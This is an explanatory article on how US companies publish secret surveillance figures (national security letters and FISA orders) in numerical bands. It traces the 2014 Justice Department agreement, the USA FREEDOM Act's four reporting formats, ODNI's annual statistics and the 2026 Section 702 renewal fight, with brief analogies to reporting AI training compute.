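# Reporting Secret-Program Figures in Numerical Bands and Ranges

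## What a published range can reveal and conceal

Banded reporting is the practice of publishing a secret number as a range. In the second half of 2025, the American telephone company AT&T received between 0 and 499 national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records. AT&T knows the exact count, but US law does not let the company publish it. AT&T's *Transparency Report* gives this range on the same web page as an exact figure, 135,842, for the ordinary demands the company answered in criminal and civil cases over those six months.

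A band is one of a fixed set of adjoining numerical ranges, such as 0–499, published in place of an exact figure. The band width is the number of values in the band, which is 500 for 0–499. PhoneArena's *FBI asked for user data without a warrant according to Google* gives an early Google figure in wider bands, with between 0 and 999 letters in a year on the accounts of 1,000 to 1,999 people.

### The secret demands behind the numbers

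A national security letter (NSL) is a demand the FBI issues without going to a judge. It can compel a company to hand over subscriber and billing records, such as the numbers a customer has dialled, but not the content of messages. The FBI can also forbid the company to reveal that the letter exists. It can do so only if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may harm national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's physical safety, according to *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on what Twitter could publish about such demands.

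FISA orders are orders or directives under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and they may demand the content of communications or other records. A special court of eleven federal judges approves most orders for surveillance inside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence can issue directives for surveillance of people abroad. The term "national security process" covers both FISA orders and national security letters (NSLs).

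A selector is an identifier, such as an email address or account name, at which the government aims a surveillance order. One person can have several selectors, so a count of selectors is not a count of people. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives the example of a "John Doe" with addresses at three email providers, who is one target with three addresses. The number of orders doesn't determine the number of selectors either, because one order can cover many. AT&T reported 0–499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, aimed at 15,000–15,999 selectors, so each order covered at least thirty on average.

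The US government keeps such things secret by classifying them. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorised official may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. The three levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment. A count can be classified like any other fact, so the number of letters a company receives may be secret even though it is publicly known that the FBI sends them.

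### Between secrecy and an exact count

Until 2014, the US government generally treated the number of national security demands a company received as classified. After Edward Snowden's leaks and requests from companies, it let five of them report these numbers in bands. The official justification, given in ODNI's *General Eric Holder on New Reporting Methods for National Security Orders* (2014), was that the public interest in the figures had come to outweigh the security reasons for withholding them.

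A band mostly gives the public a sense of scale. Even AT&T's vague figure shows that it received at most 499 letters against 135,842 ordinary demands, or no more than one letter for every 272 demands. Bands can also show change, if the change is big enough. Reuters' *Apple sees sharp increase in US national security requests* (2017) gave Apple's count as 13,250–13,499 requests in the first half of 2017, up from 2,750–2,999 a year before. The total had more than quadrupled, wherever the true numbers fell within those bands.

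A published range lets the agency withhold exact figures. In the Twitter case, Jay Tabb, then head of the FBI's National Security Branch, said that small rises and falls in those figures would show whether investigators were concentrating on a particular platform. He said that separate figures for content and other records would show what kind of information they were collecting there, and that revealing that a company had received a certain type of order would point to a capability. The Ninth Circuit accepted this account, though it relied mainly on classified declarations, so outsiders can judge the reasoning but not the evidence.

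Suppose a small messaging service receives no orders in one half-year and six in the next. If it published those numbers, a user with something to hide would know that an investigation had probably begun. If it reports 0–499 for both periods, he can't see the change, but law-abiding customers also can't tell whether the service received no orders or 499.

### The forms a coarse figure can take

Bands are only one way of blurring a number. Six forms matter here, and they blur it in different ways.

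- A fixed-width band has the same width all the way up the scale. Section 1874, the part of the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 that governs company reports, uses widths of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100, in the text that FindLaw reprints. With a width of 250, the series runs 0–249, 250–499 and so on.
- An order-of-magnitude band runs from one power of ten to the next. An agency with 40,000 computer chips would report 10,000–99,999.
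- A rounded total is a single figure with the last digits removed: 4,812 weapons become "about 4,800". If the agency rounds to the nearest hundred, the true number lies between 4,750 and 4,849. If it doesn't disclose its rounding rule, nobody outside knows how wide the hidden range is.
- A ceiling is a published maximum that the secret figure is said not to exceed. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* requires the director of national intelligence to publish certain small estimates only as "fewer than 500".
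- A threshold gives one bit of information, crossed or not crossed. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, directs agencies to set up a classified testing process that will determine, as The American Bazaar reported, when an AI system counts as a "covered frontier model". If officials announced only the result for a given system, the public would know which side of the line it fell on without knowing where the line was.
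- A capability tier is a named level of what an AI system can do, such as "High" or "Critical", and it rests on written criteria instead of a single measured number. A developer who rates a system "High" for hacking skill implies that it met the criteria for "High" and fell short of "Critical". How far short, the label doesn't show.

A fixed-width band becomes more precise, relative to the number it contains, as that number grows. Apple reported that FISA requests for content affected 75,500–75,999 accounts in the first half of 2025, which gives the figure to within one percent. For the same period it reported 0–499 NSLs, which could mean none. An order-of-magnitude band avoids this unevenness, but it is imprecise for numbers of any size because its top is always about ten times its bottom.

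In either kind of series, the lowest band usually includes zero, and the highest may be open-ended, meaning it has no upper limit. The Ninth Circuit gives the example of a company with one FISA order for content, three for other records and no NSLs, which would have to report 0–499 in all three categories. (Only the lowest band in each series begins at zero, as Apple's band of 500–999 FISA content requests shows, although the court writes that every band does.) An open-ended band of "more than 10 trillion tokens", where a token is a short chunk of text that an AI model learns from, covers both 11 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

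### Hidden numbers and unknown numbers

A published range can conceal a number the publisher knows or express uncertainty about one it doesn't know, and the two kinds can look identical on paper. When AT&T reports receiving 0–499 national security letters, the range conceals a count the company could find in its own files. If an intelligence agency estimates that a foreign rival owns between 20,000 and 60,000 advanced chips, the range reflects real uncertainty, because the agency has no file containing the exact number.

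A figure's format doesn't reliably show whether it is exact or estimated. ODNI puts the number of foreigners targeted in 2025 under Section 702, the part of FISA that covers non-Americans abroad, at 349,823, up from 291,824 the year before. Both figures are given to the last digit, but ODNI labels them as estimates, and the law requires only a "good faith estimate". AT&T, by contrast, reports a range for a number it knows exactly.

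A single figure can be both uncertain and deliberately concealed. The "fewer than 500" rule in the U.S. Code applies to estimates of how many phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers the government gathered under certain FISA orders. Officials first estimate the total, then withhold the exact result if it is below 500. In 2025 the government obtained one order for a pen register, a device that records whom a phone or account contacts but not what anyone says. ODNI estimated 19,484 identifiers for that order, so it could publish the figure. Had the estimate been 400, readers would have seen only "fewer than 500."

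Readers should treat a range that conceals a known number differently from one that expresses uncertainty. If the reporter is honest, a concealing band certainly contains the true number, but there is no particular reason to favour the middle. An estimate usually comes with a best guess, and the truth may fall outside its range. Better research can narrow an estimate's range, whereas a concealing band narrows only when someone decides to narrow it. An inspector with the right clearance could check AT&T's band against the company's files, but to test an estimate of foreign chips she would have to examine the method and data behind it. A government also has an obvious temptation to present a concealing band as an estimate and claim not to know a number it has chosen not to publish.

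### The mosaic argument

A count of letters contains no names, dates or subjects of investigation. The usual argument for hiding it anyway, known as the mosaic argument, is that harmless facts become revealing when someone combines them.

Suppose two email services each publish exact quarterly counts of surveillance orders, and a spy ring leaves the first service for the second in March. If the first service's count then falls and the second's rises, the ring has reason to think that investigators followed it. If the second's count stays at zero, the ring has reason to feel safe. Neither company's figures would give away much alone. Tabb made a similar argument in the Twitter case, saying that if one company won the right to publish detailed figures, others would do the same, and adversaries could assemble a "comprehensive picture" of government surveillance.

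The White House order on classification supports this argument by letting officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional connection. Courts have taken up the argument too. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, a post on a national security blog, cites the federal appeals court in Washington, which repeated the Supreme Court's point that what looks "trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a wider view.

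Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, grants that separate harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, but adds that people usually offer this as an argument for secrecy rather than as a statement of fact. The argument has no natural stopping point, because any fact could reveal something when combined with others, and an official who relies on it can refuse to say what would be revealed on the ground that this is secret too. The classification order limits the argument somewhat by requiring that the additional connection itself meet the standard for classification and that the separate items not already reveal it.

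The argument seems stronger the more finely the figures are divided. It is fairly convincing for counts broken down by company, type of order and short period, because a target could act on those details. It looks weak for a single national total per year, especially since the government itself, through ODNI, publishes such totals without bands.

### Training compute, and four questions for any range

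The same considerations would apply to a state AI project, meaning a frontier AI program that a government runs, owns or classifies. Such a project might want to blur its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers that may have a fractional part, and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The mosaic worry also applies, because anyone who learns how many chips a project used, how fast they ran and for how long can estimate the training compute.

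Whether the secret is a count of letters or an amount of computation, readers can judge a published range by asking who reports it, who chose its width, what they can infer from it, and who can check it.

It matters who reports a figure because the organization reporting it has an interest in how it looks. A telephone company would like its customers to think that surveillance is rare, and an agency may want to look restrained to voters and formidable to adversaries. A figure is easier to check when two parties have the same count, as AT&T and the FBI do for the national security letters the FBI sends AT&T.

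Congress fixed in advance the width of the ranges that all companies use in their reports. An agency that picks its range after seeing the number has more influence over what readers infer. If it had 1,020 orders, it could publish "500 to 1,500" and suggest that the total might well be under 1,000.

Readers can often infer more than a single band suggests by comparing it with earlier bands and other published figures, as in Apple's case, but they can infer less when every small company reports the same 0–499 year after year.

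Checking is the hardest of the four, because customers who read AT&T's page can't tell a false band from a true one. The FBI can, since it sent the letters, and so could a judge or a congressional committee with access to the records.

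## The January 2014 agreement between the Justice Department and five technology companies

American companies first published bands under a private arrangement with the FBI. In early 2013, the bureau let Google and Microsoft report how many NSLs they received each year, and how many accounts the letters affected, in ranges of 1,000. Google had received 0–999 letters in each year since 2009, according to The Next Web's *Google now says how many National Security Letter requests it gets* (2013). Google said it used ranges because the FBI and the Justice Department feared that exact numbers might reveal information about investigations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought that even these ranges shed "some limited light" on the letters. McCabe (2013), then acting head of the FBI's National Security Branch, wrote in his sworn *Declaration of Andrew G. McCabe*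 that neither company planned to publish anything similar about FISA orders.

They changed their minds in June 2013, when the Guardian and the Washington Post published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency. The newspapers reported that the government could directly access the central servers of Google and other internet companies. Google (2013) called this false in a filing to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves FISA orders. It said the stories were hurting its business and that it needed to answer them with more than generalities.

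### A single total for every kind of demand

The FBI offered the companies what McCabe called "one aggregate bucket". Every six months, a company could publish the total number of demands it had received from all American authorities, from local police to the FBI, and the number of accounts affected. Both figures had to be in ranges of 1,000, and the company could not say how many of the demands, if any, came under FISA. The FBI reasoned that there were so many criminal demands that nobody could spot FISA orders among them, or even a significant rise in them.

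Microsoft and Facebook published their totals on June 14. For the second half of 2012, Microsoft reported receiving 6,000–7,000 demands affecting 31,000–32,000 consumer accounts. Facebook reported 9,000–10,000 demands affecting 18,000–19,000 accounts, when it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. This was enough for Facebook's immediate purpose, because even if every demand had been secret, they would have affected fewer than one account in 57,000, which is hard to reconcile with the government having free access to everyone's data. Apple, Yahoo and AOL also accepted the FBI's terms.

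Google refused to publish a single combined total, which would have required it to give up the exact counts of criminal demands and separate ranges for NSLs that it already published. It could keep those figures only if it published nothing about FISA. In a statement in The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook, Microsoft allowed to reveal more about government data requests*, Google said that lumping the categories together "would be a step back for users". Twitter's legal director agreed, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Releases Government Data Request Numbers* (2013).

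The ban on publishing both sets of figures kept readers from subtracting one from the other. If a company reported 6,000–6,999 demands of all kinds and exactly 5,900 criminal ones, readers would know that it had received between 100 and 1,099 secret demands.

Apple accepted the single total but complained, in a brief supporting the companies that went to court, that the FBI had made it combine national security demands with requests from police investigating robberies or searching for missing children (Apple, 2013). Its November 2013 report could give only 1,000–2,000 demands affecting 2,000–3,000 accounts, from which customers could learn almost nothing about secret surveillance.

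### Five motions in the surveillance court

On June 18, 2013, Google asked the surveillance court to declare that the company had a First Amendment right to publish the total number of FISA requests it received and the number of accounts they covered. Microsoft filed a similar motion the next day. Google was then still willing to report these figures in bands of 1,000, starting at zero.

The court extended the government's deadline six times while the two sides negotiated. They reached an impasse, and on September 9 Google and Microsoft asked to disclose more. Google now wanted to publish eight exact FISA figures. Microsoft also wanted to separate requests for content from requests for other records. Yahoo and Facebook filed their own motions that day, and LinkedIn followed on September 17, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *In re Motion for Declaratory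 Judgment of a First Amendment Right*.

Shortly before this, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper had announced that the government would publish yearly national totals for each type of order. Google argued that the government could hardly justify suppressing a company's numbers while proposing to publish actual numbers itself. Government lawyers replied that a national total doesn't show which company received the orders.

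The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response of the United States to Motions for Declaratory Judgment* (2013) described three ways in which company figures could help an adversary. An adversary could see which providers the government was able to monitor, and move to another. He could tell when the government gained access to a new service. He could also work out which services it monitored little or not at all, and use those to plan an attack. The department asked the court to defer to the FBI, which had classified the figures as Secret. The FBI's Andrew McCabe applied that classification even to the two totals in Google's original motion.

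Apple doubted that the numbers had been classified all along. When the FBI turned down its request in June, the bureau's general counsel had not mentioned classification. He had offered the single total as a matter of discretion, saying that the FBI would not enforce its secrecy rules against a company that kept to the terms. Apple also asked why disclosing a total of 6,500 requests of all kinds would harm national security when disclosing a range of 6,000–7,000 would not, and pointed out that the government's brief didn't try to explain the difference.

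This is a good objection to using ranges for the single total. The FBI itself said that the large number of criminal demands already hid the secret ones, so it isn't clear what the ranges added. The objection is weaker against ranges for FISA orders alone, where only the range would hide a small change.

Parts of the government's argument were in classified material that the companies' lawyers could not read, and the lawyers asked the judges to strike it. The two sides ended the case before the judges decided who was right about the numbers.

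### Option One and Option Two

On January 17, 2014, President Obama gave a speech on intelligence reform. Ten days later, after a month of discussions with the chief lawyers of Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo, Deputy Attorney General James Cole wrote to them. In the letter, the U.S. Department of Justice (2014) offered the companies two ways to report the demands they received. Under either, a company could report criminal demands without restriction, so it could give exact numbers.

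Under Option One, a company could also publish six separate figures, each in bands of 1,000 starting with 0–999:

- the number of NSLs it received
- the number of customer accounts affected by NSLs
- the number of FISA orders for content
- the number of customer selectors targeted under those content orders
- the number of FISA orders for non-content
- the number of customer selectors targeted under those non-content orders

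Under Option Two, a company could publish only two figures about national security process, but in narrower bands of 250, starting with 0–249. The figures were the combined number of NSLs and FISA orders and the total number of customer selectors targeted under them.

Which option told customers more depended on the company. A small company with 40 NSLs, 30 FISA orders for content and 5 for non-content would report 0–999 three times under Option One, so the total could be as high as 2,997. Under Option Two it would report 0–249, which is much more reassuring. A large company might prefer Option One because it could show how many selectors the government had targeted for content, since collecting content is more intrusive than requesting billing records. Congress later set its own bands in the USA FREEDOM Act, some of them narrower.

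Option One let Google report four banded figures about FISA. Google had first asked to report two, in bands of the same width, and later asked to report eight exact figures. The government was therefore allowing more detail than Google had originally requested, four months after McCabe told the court that granting that first request would endanger national security.

The agreement did not settle how to report the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The government was then running such a program, but Obama had ordered an end to it in its existing form. Cole noted that how to report any future bulk collection would depend on what replaced the program.

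### The six-month and two-year delays

Companies that chose Option One could publish new figures every six months. Their FISA figures had to be at least six months old, but their NSL figures did not. For example, a report published on July 1, 2015, would give FISA data for the period ending December 31, 2014.

A longer delay applied to what Cole called a "New Capability Order". This was the first FISA order a company received for a platform, product or service, if the government decided that disclosing it would reveal surveillance of that service for the first time. The company had to leave the order out of its figures for two years after the end of the reporting period in which it was received. For example, a company that received such an order for a new video-calling service in late 2014 would leave it out of the July 2015 report and first include it on January 1, 2017. After that, the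 normal six-month delay would apply to orders of the same type.

The longer delay did not cover an improved version of an existing public product if the company had already disclosed FISA orders of the same type for that product. Without that exception, the government might have treated every software update as a new service.

The two-year rule addressed the government's fear that company figures would show when it gained access to a new service. A band of 1,000 would usually hide one extra order, but if that order covered 3,000 selectors, the published band for selectors would change.

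Because of the extra delay for New Capability Orders, a FISA band could understate the full total even when the company followed the rules. A company with 900 ordinary selectors and another 300 under a New Capability Order would publish 0–999, although the real figure was 1,200. Cole therefore let companies add a general warning that their reports might or might not include orders subject to the delay, but they could not say whether they had received one. The warning was accurate but not very informative, since a company with no such orders could print the same words.

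Cole described both delays under Option One only. Zwillinger and Sachs, lawyers at the firm that represented Yahoo, likewise listed them as extra restrictions on companies that chose to separate their figures by type.

### A declassification and a dismissal

On the same day as Cole's letter, government lawyers told the court that Clapper had declassified the figures to the extent that the letter allowed. Without declassification, the letter would not have been enough. Clapper had used a provision of the executive order on classification that lets officials release information at their discretion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014), the government would no longer treat those disclosures as illegal under any of the rules protecting classified information. The government also claimed that the letter set the limits for "other similarly situated companies", which Twitter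 later disputed in court.

Holder and Clapper (2014), in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Eric Holder and Director of National Intelligence*, maintained that the figures had been "properly classified until today" and didn't withdraw the government's earlier warnings about harm. In their view, Google's original request had been dangerous in September and became acceptable by January because officials now gave more weight to the public interest.

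The companies then dropped their motions. Lawyers for both sides agreed in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Stipulation for Voluntary Dismissal of Action* (2014) to dismiss all five "without prejudice", which left the companies free to bring the same claims again. The document contains no other terms.

The agreement was a settlement in the sense that the two sides had negotiated a compromise, and the Clearinghouse classifies the outcome as a settlement in the form of a voluntary dismissal. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not order the government to honor the compromise, and *Misc. 13-03*, the court's public page for the case, lists no settlement agreement. Microsoft's law firm, on its blog Inside Privacy, wrote only that the companies voluntarily dismissed their lawsuits after the government announced a new policy. "Agreement" is a fair description as long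 as it doesn't suggest that the companies had won a right to use the bands. The government had given them permission, and the court had not ruled on whether the First Amendment entitled them to anything more.

### The first reports

Apple published first, on January 27 itself, using the combined total of Option Two. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn followed in early February, and AT&T on February 18. Apple and AT&T were not among the five companies that received Cole's letter.

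The table gives Microsoft's bands for FISA content orders. *Tech Companies Release Details On Surveillance Data*, a report from the Illinois public broadcaster WILL, gives some of the Google and Facebook figures.

| Company | Period | FISA orders for content | Accounts or users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July–December 2011 | 0–999 | 11,000–11,999 |
| Microsoft | January–June 2012 | 0–999 | 11,000–11,999 |
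| Microsoft | July–December 2012 | 0–999 | 16,000–16,999 |
| Google | July–December 2012 | 0–999 | 12,000–12,999 |
| Microsoft | January–June 2013 | 0–999 | 15,000–15,999 |
| Facebook | January–June 2013 | 0–999 | 5,000–5,999 |

The column for orders is almost useless because every entry is the same. The companies reported the same band of secret requests for the first half of 2013, so one could have received 5 orders and another 900, but Anderson (2014), in *More companies report under loosened rules on national security orders*, wrote that they had received "the same number". NDTV reported that Microsoft, Google and Facebook also each gave 0–999 for non-content FISA orders in that half-year.

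The account figures are more informative. They show that Microsoft's content orders reached at least 4,001 more accounts in the second half of 2012 than in the first. In June 2013, Microsoft had reported that demands of every kind affected 31,000–32,000 consumer accounts in the second half of 2012. It now reported that FISA content orders alone affected 16,000–16,999 accounts or identifiers in that period. The comparison is rough, because the later figure covered all of Microsoft's services and included orders that were merely active during the period. Still, it suggests that secret orders for content could have accounted for about half of the earlier total. Readers could not have worked this out from the total alone, which is the best evidence that Google was right to want the categories reported separately.

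Microsoft noted that it did not always hand anything over after receiving an order. Its NSL figures ran through December 2013, but its FISA figures ended in June because of the six-month delay.

EFF objected that a company could not state under either option that it had received no NSLs, because the lowest band always included numbers above zero. IEEE Spectrum's *Internet Giants Disclose FISA Surveillance Requests For Customer Data* reported that watchdog groups also doubted the public had learned much, since nearly every company had received fewer than 1,000 requests in each half-year.

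The government could answer that this vagueness was deliberate, since adversaries could use a published zero to identify a safe service. That argument is serious for a small service with a few suspicious customers. It is weaker for a company the size of Google, because a spy would learn very little about his own account from knowing whether the company received 50 FISA orders or 900.

Microsoft was pleased to have "concrete data" at last, and used it to argue that it had not received bulk demands like those then in the news for telephone records. But it also pointed out that the bands covered only demands made through legal process. In October 2013 the Washington Post had reported that governments were tapping the cables between data centres belonging to some of Microsoft's competitors. The bands would not include any such tapping, because the companies would have received no order to count.

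## The four reporting options in the USA FREEDOM Act

The bands of January 2014 depended on the government's permission, which Congress replaced with a statute on June 2, 2015. Section 602 of the U.S. Congress' *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (2015) requires annual statistics from the government, and section 603 lets companies publish figures about themselves. They are now sections 1873 and 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

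Section 1874 covers any company that has received an NSL or a FISA order with a secrecy requirement. The company may publish its numbers in one of four formats, or publish nothing. The table sets out the rules from the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* and names each format by its band width.

| Format | Lowest band | What the company counts | Period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0–999 | NSLs; FISA orders for content; FISA orders for non-content; the selectors under each, with non-content selectors divided by legal authority | Half a year | None for NSLs; at least 180 days for FISA; 540 days for a newly targeted service |
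| 500 | 0–499 | The same, but without dividing the non-content selectors | Half a year | The same as for the 1,000 format |
| 250 | 0–249 | All national security process in one total; all selectors in another | Half a year | None |
| 100 | 0–99 | The same two totals | One year | At least one year |

### What a narrower band costs

In most of the table, narrower bands reveal less about which legal power the government used. The 500 format separates FBI letters from FISA orders, and content from other records. The 250 and 100 formats combine all of these into one total. The 100 format also adds a one-year delay, so an order that arrives in January 2026 can't appear in a calendar-year report until the end of 2027.

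The 250 format is the most up to date of the four because it covers the previous 180 days, with no delay even for FISA orders.

It is harder to see why any company would choose the 1,000 format, which has the same delays as the 500 format and bands twice as wide. In return, it divides the non-content selectors more finely, apparently allowing separate figures for pen registers, business records and the continuing collection of call records. That breakdown now covers almost nothing, though it may have seemed worth having in 2015. The National Security Agency stopped collecting call records under this power in 2019, and the power expired in March 2020. ODNI counted one pen-register order and three business-records orders nationwide in 2025.

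### New services and private agreements

The 1,000 and 500 formats keep the 2014 letter's extra wait for newly targeted services and its exception for improved versions of existing products. Congress shortened the wait from two years to 540 days, and it now starts when the order arrives instead of at the end of the reporting period. For an order that arrived on July 1, 2014, the wait would have ended on December 23, 2015, instead of January 1, 2017.

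Because of the shorter wait, an order for a new service may never show up in a band. A company that reports on schedule covers FISA orders between about six and twelve months old. When it reports on the half-year in which the new-service order was issued, that order is still too recent to include. By the time the 540 days are up, the company is reporting on later orders, and section 1874 doesn't require it to go back and correct the earlier report. The order could still be counted if the company made the correction anyway or counted every order still in force, as Microsoft did in 2014.

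The 250 format has no such wait, presumably because readers can't tell whether FISA orders or ordinary FBI letters caused a rise in its total.

Subsection (c) allows the government and a company to agree to publish the same information at another time or in a form other than the four formats. In principle, they could agree on exact numbers. But the government has no duty to negotiate, and Congress set no test for when it should agree, so the clause helps a company only if the government is already willing.

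### One half-year in four formats

Suppose that in one half-year a company receives 180 NSLs aimed at 300 selectors, 40 FISA orders for content aimed at 620 selectors, and 5 FISA orders for non-content aimed at 8 selectors. That makes 225 demands aimed at 928 selectors, if no selector appears twice. The table shows what the company could publish for that half-year.

| Figure | True number | 1,000 format | 500 format | 250 format |
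|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSLs | 180 | 0–999 | 0–499 | – |
| Selectors under NSLs | 300 | 0–999 | 0–499 | – |
| FISA content orders | 40 | 0–999 | 0–499 | – |
| Selectors under content orders | 620 | 0–999 | 500–999 | – |
| FISA non-content orders | 5 | 0–999 | 0–499 | – |
| Selectors under non-content orders | 8 | 0–999 | 0–499 | – |
| All demands | 225 | – | – | 0–249 |
| All selectors | 928 | – | – | 750–999 |

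In the 1,000 format, every line is the same. A company that had received one letter and nothing else would publish an identical report.

The only informative line in the 500 format is the 500–999 selectors under content orders. Customers learn from it that the government sought the content of communications linked to at least 500 addresses or accounts. They learn much less about the overall totals, because the bands add up to anywhere from 0 to 1,497 demands, aimed at 500 to 1,997 selectors.

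The 250 format narrows the range for each total about sixfold, to at most 249 demands covering 750–999 selectors. But customers can't tell from it whether the government sought anyone's messages, because all 928 selectors could have come from requests for billing records, or all from orders for content.

For the annual 100 format, suppose the second half of the year is identical to the first. The company would have 450 demands on 1,856 selectors and publish 400–499 and 1,800–1,899. Two reports in the 250 format would add up to 0–498 demands and 1,500–1,998 selectors, so the annual format is much more precise, especially about the demands.

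The formats also differ in how soon the company can publish. If the first half-year ran from January to June 2026, the company could publish its 250-format report in July 2026. In the 500 format, it could publish the NSL figures in July but would have to hold the FISA figures until late December. It could not publish the 100-format report for the whole of 2026 until the end of 2027.

The best format depends on what the figures are meant to show. Someone worried that the government is reading messages should prefer the 500 format, because it has the narrowest bands of any format that separates content from everything else. A small company that wants to show how rarely the FBI demands data from it does better with the 100 format.

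### How Congress arrived at the widths

Two of the four band widths, 1,000 and 250, came from the 2014 letter. In May 2014, the House of Representatives passed a first version of the USA FREEDOM Act that would have essentially put both into law. In July, Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced a version that added the other two, bands of 500 with a breakdown and annual bands of 100. Leahy's bill stalled in the Senate that November, when it got 58 of the 60 votes it needed to go forward. The act that passed in June 2015 kept all four.

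The Act does not explain why it chose these band widths. A start-up and a company with a billion users choose from the same list. If Congress had worked out how many orders an adversary would need to see before learning something useful, the widths would probably depend on a company's size or on how much its counts usually change. They look more like the result of bargaining that began from the figures the Justice Department had already accepted. Companies got bands half as wide for the detailed report, and a still narrower band if they were willing to wait.

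The widths could still be right, but there is no particular reason to treat the exact figures of 500 and 100 as measures of danger, and subsection (c) implies that other formats may be safe too.

### What companies publish now

Apple uses the 500 format. For the first half of 2025, it reported 500–999 FISA requests for non-content, affecting 62,500–62,999 accounts, in addition to the content requests and NSLs described earlier. Apple counts the accounts for which it provided data, whereas the category in section 1874 is the number of selectors the government targeted. A company that counts as Apple does could therefore report fewer accounts than the government targeted if it successfully resisted some demands or had no data to give.

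In 2017, Apple instead reported combined totals in bands of 250. The newer format shows customers the division between content and other records, but its bands can't be added up to an equally precise total, so the newer figures can't be compared precisely with the older ones.

Google also uses bands of 500. For the second half of 2023, it reported 0–499 FISA requests for non-content data, affecting 31,500–31,999 accounts. As in the first reports of 2014, only the account figure is informative.

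The AI developer Anthropic uses the 100 format. It reported 0–99 letters, orders and directives for the whole of 2024, aimed at 0–99 accounts. This is a sensible choice for a company that receives few demands, because customers know that there were at most 99. The drawback is that Anthropic could not publish the 2024 figures until the very end of 2025, and customers can't infer much from them about demands on a fast-growing AI service two years later.

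AT&T uses bands of 500 for its NSLs and FISA content orders but a band of 1,000 for the selectors under those orders, a combination that section 1874 doesn't list. The government has little reason to object when a company reveals less than it could, and subsection (c) would allow the two sides to agree on the combination anyway.

### The government's own annual count

While companies must blur their numbers, section 1873 requires the director of national intelligence to publish national ones every April. The U.S. Code asks for the total number of orders under each main power, and for the total number of NSLs. For the people those orders target, it asks only for a good faith estimate. These are some of the figures ODNI published for 2025:

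| National figure | 2025 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Court orders on Section 702, including one denial | 3 | Count |
| Targets of FISA orders based on probable cause | 606 | Estimate |
| Pen-register orders | 1 | Count |
| Business-records orders | 3 | Count |
| Identifiers collected under business-records orders | 268,369 | Estimate |

A probable-cause order requires a judge to find good reason to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The identifiers in the last row are the phone numbers and email addresses of the targets and of everyone in contact with them. Eight orders produced an estimated 63,260 identifiers in 2024. The number of orders had fallen, but the number of identifiers had more than quadrupled.

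The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 NSLs a year from 2023 to 2025. One letter can contain several requests. If it names three email addresses at one provider, ODNI counts one letter and three requests. The letters contained between 29,203 and 37,267 requests a year.

In the pen-register row, the government disclosed a count of one, and even that the target was not an American. But Anthropic can't tell its customers whether it received 1 demand in 2024 or 99. Small numbers therefore can't be dangerous in themselves, so the case for bands has to rest on the connection between a number and a particular company.

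The two sets of figures use different units, so they can't be used to work out, for instance, Apple's share of the national total. Apple reported at least 500 FISA requests for non-content in six months of 2025, yet ODNI counted only four pen-register and business-records orders in the whole year. Most of Apple's requests presumably came under Section 702, which lets a single court order approve a whole category of surveillance, after which the government sends demands to individual companies. ODNI counts the court order, while each company counts the demands it receives.

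Even the counts can be unreliable. ODNI sometimes revises earlier figures after audits or legal reviews, and a dispute in 2026 showed that it also depends on agencies to recognise what they are supposed to count. According to ODNI, the FBI made 7,413 searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans in 2025. In March 2026 the surveillance court criticised the use of filters that let analysts pick out an American's messages without following the rules for such searches. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that agencies could leave these searches out of the annual count. If they did, the true figure is higher than 7,413, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The ruling was still secret in late October, 44 days after the legal deadline for releasing it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused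 of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

### The 2026 fight over Section 702

Congress has changed the government's reporting duties more readily than the bands companies use to report. In 2024, when it last renewed Section 702, it amended section 1873 to require more reporting on the FBI's searches for Americans' information. It has amended section 1874, which sets the companies' bands, only once, in 2018, to correct a comma and a garbled phrase.

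Section 702 was due to expire again in April 2026. Congress first extended it to April 30, then to June 12 through a second stopgap law (U.S. Congress, 2026). Neither law changed the bands or the annual statistics.

The House also passed a longer renewal on April 29, which would have run to 2029. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), its main reforms concerned the FBI's searches. FBI staff would have needed a lawyer's approval before searching for an American's information, and would have had to send ODNI a written justification for each search. Intentional misuse could have meant up to five years in prison. The summary in Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* also lists monthly reviews by ODNI, but doesn't mention company reports. In June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, so it changed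 neither section.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12. Surveillance continued because the court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets the government use such an approval until it expires. By November 18, Congress still hadn't decided whether to put a renewal into the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The main dispute in Congress was over whether the government should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications.

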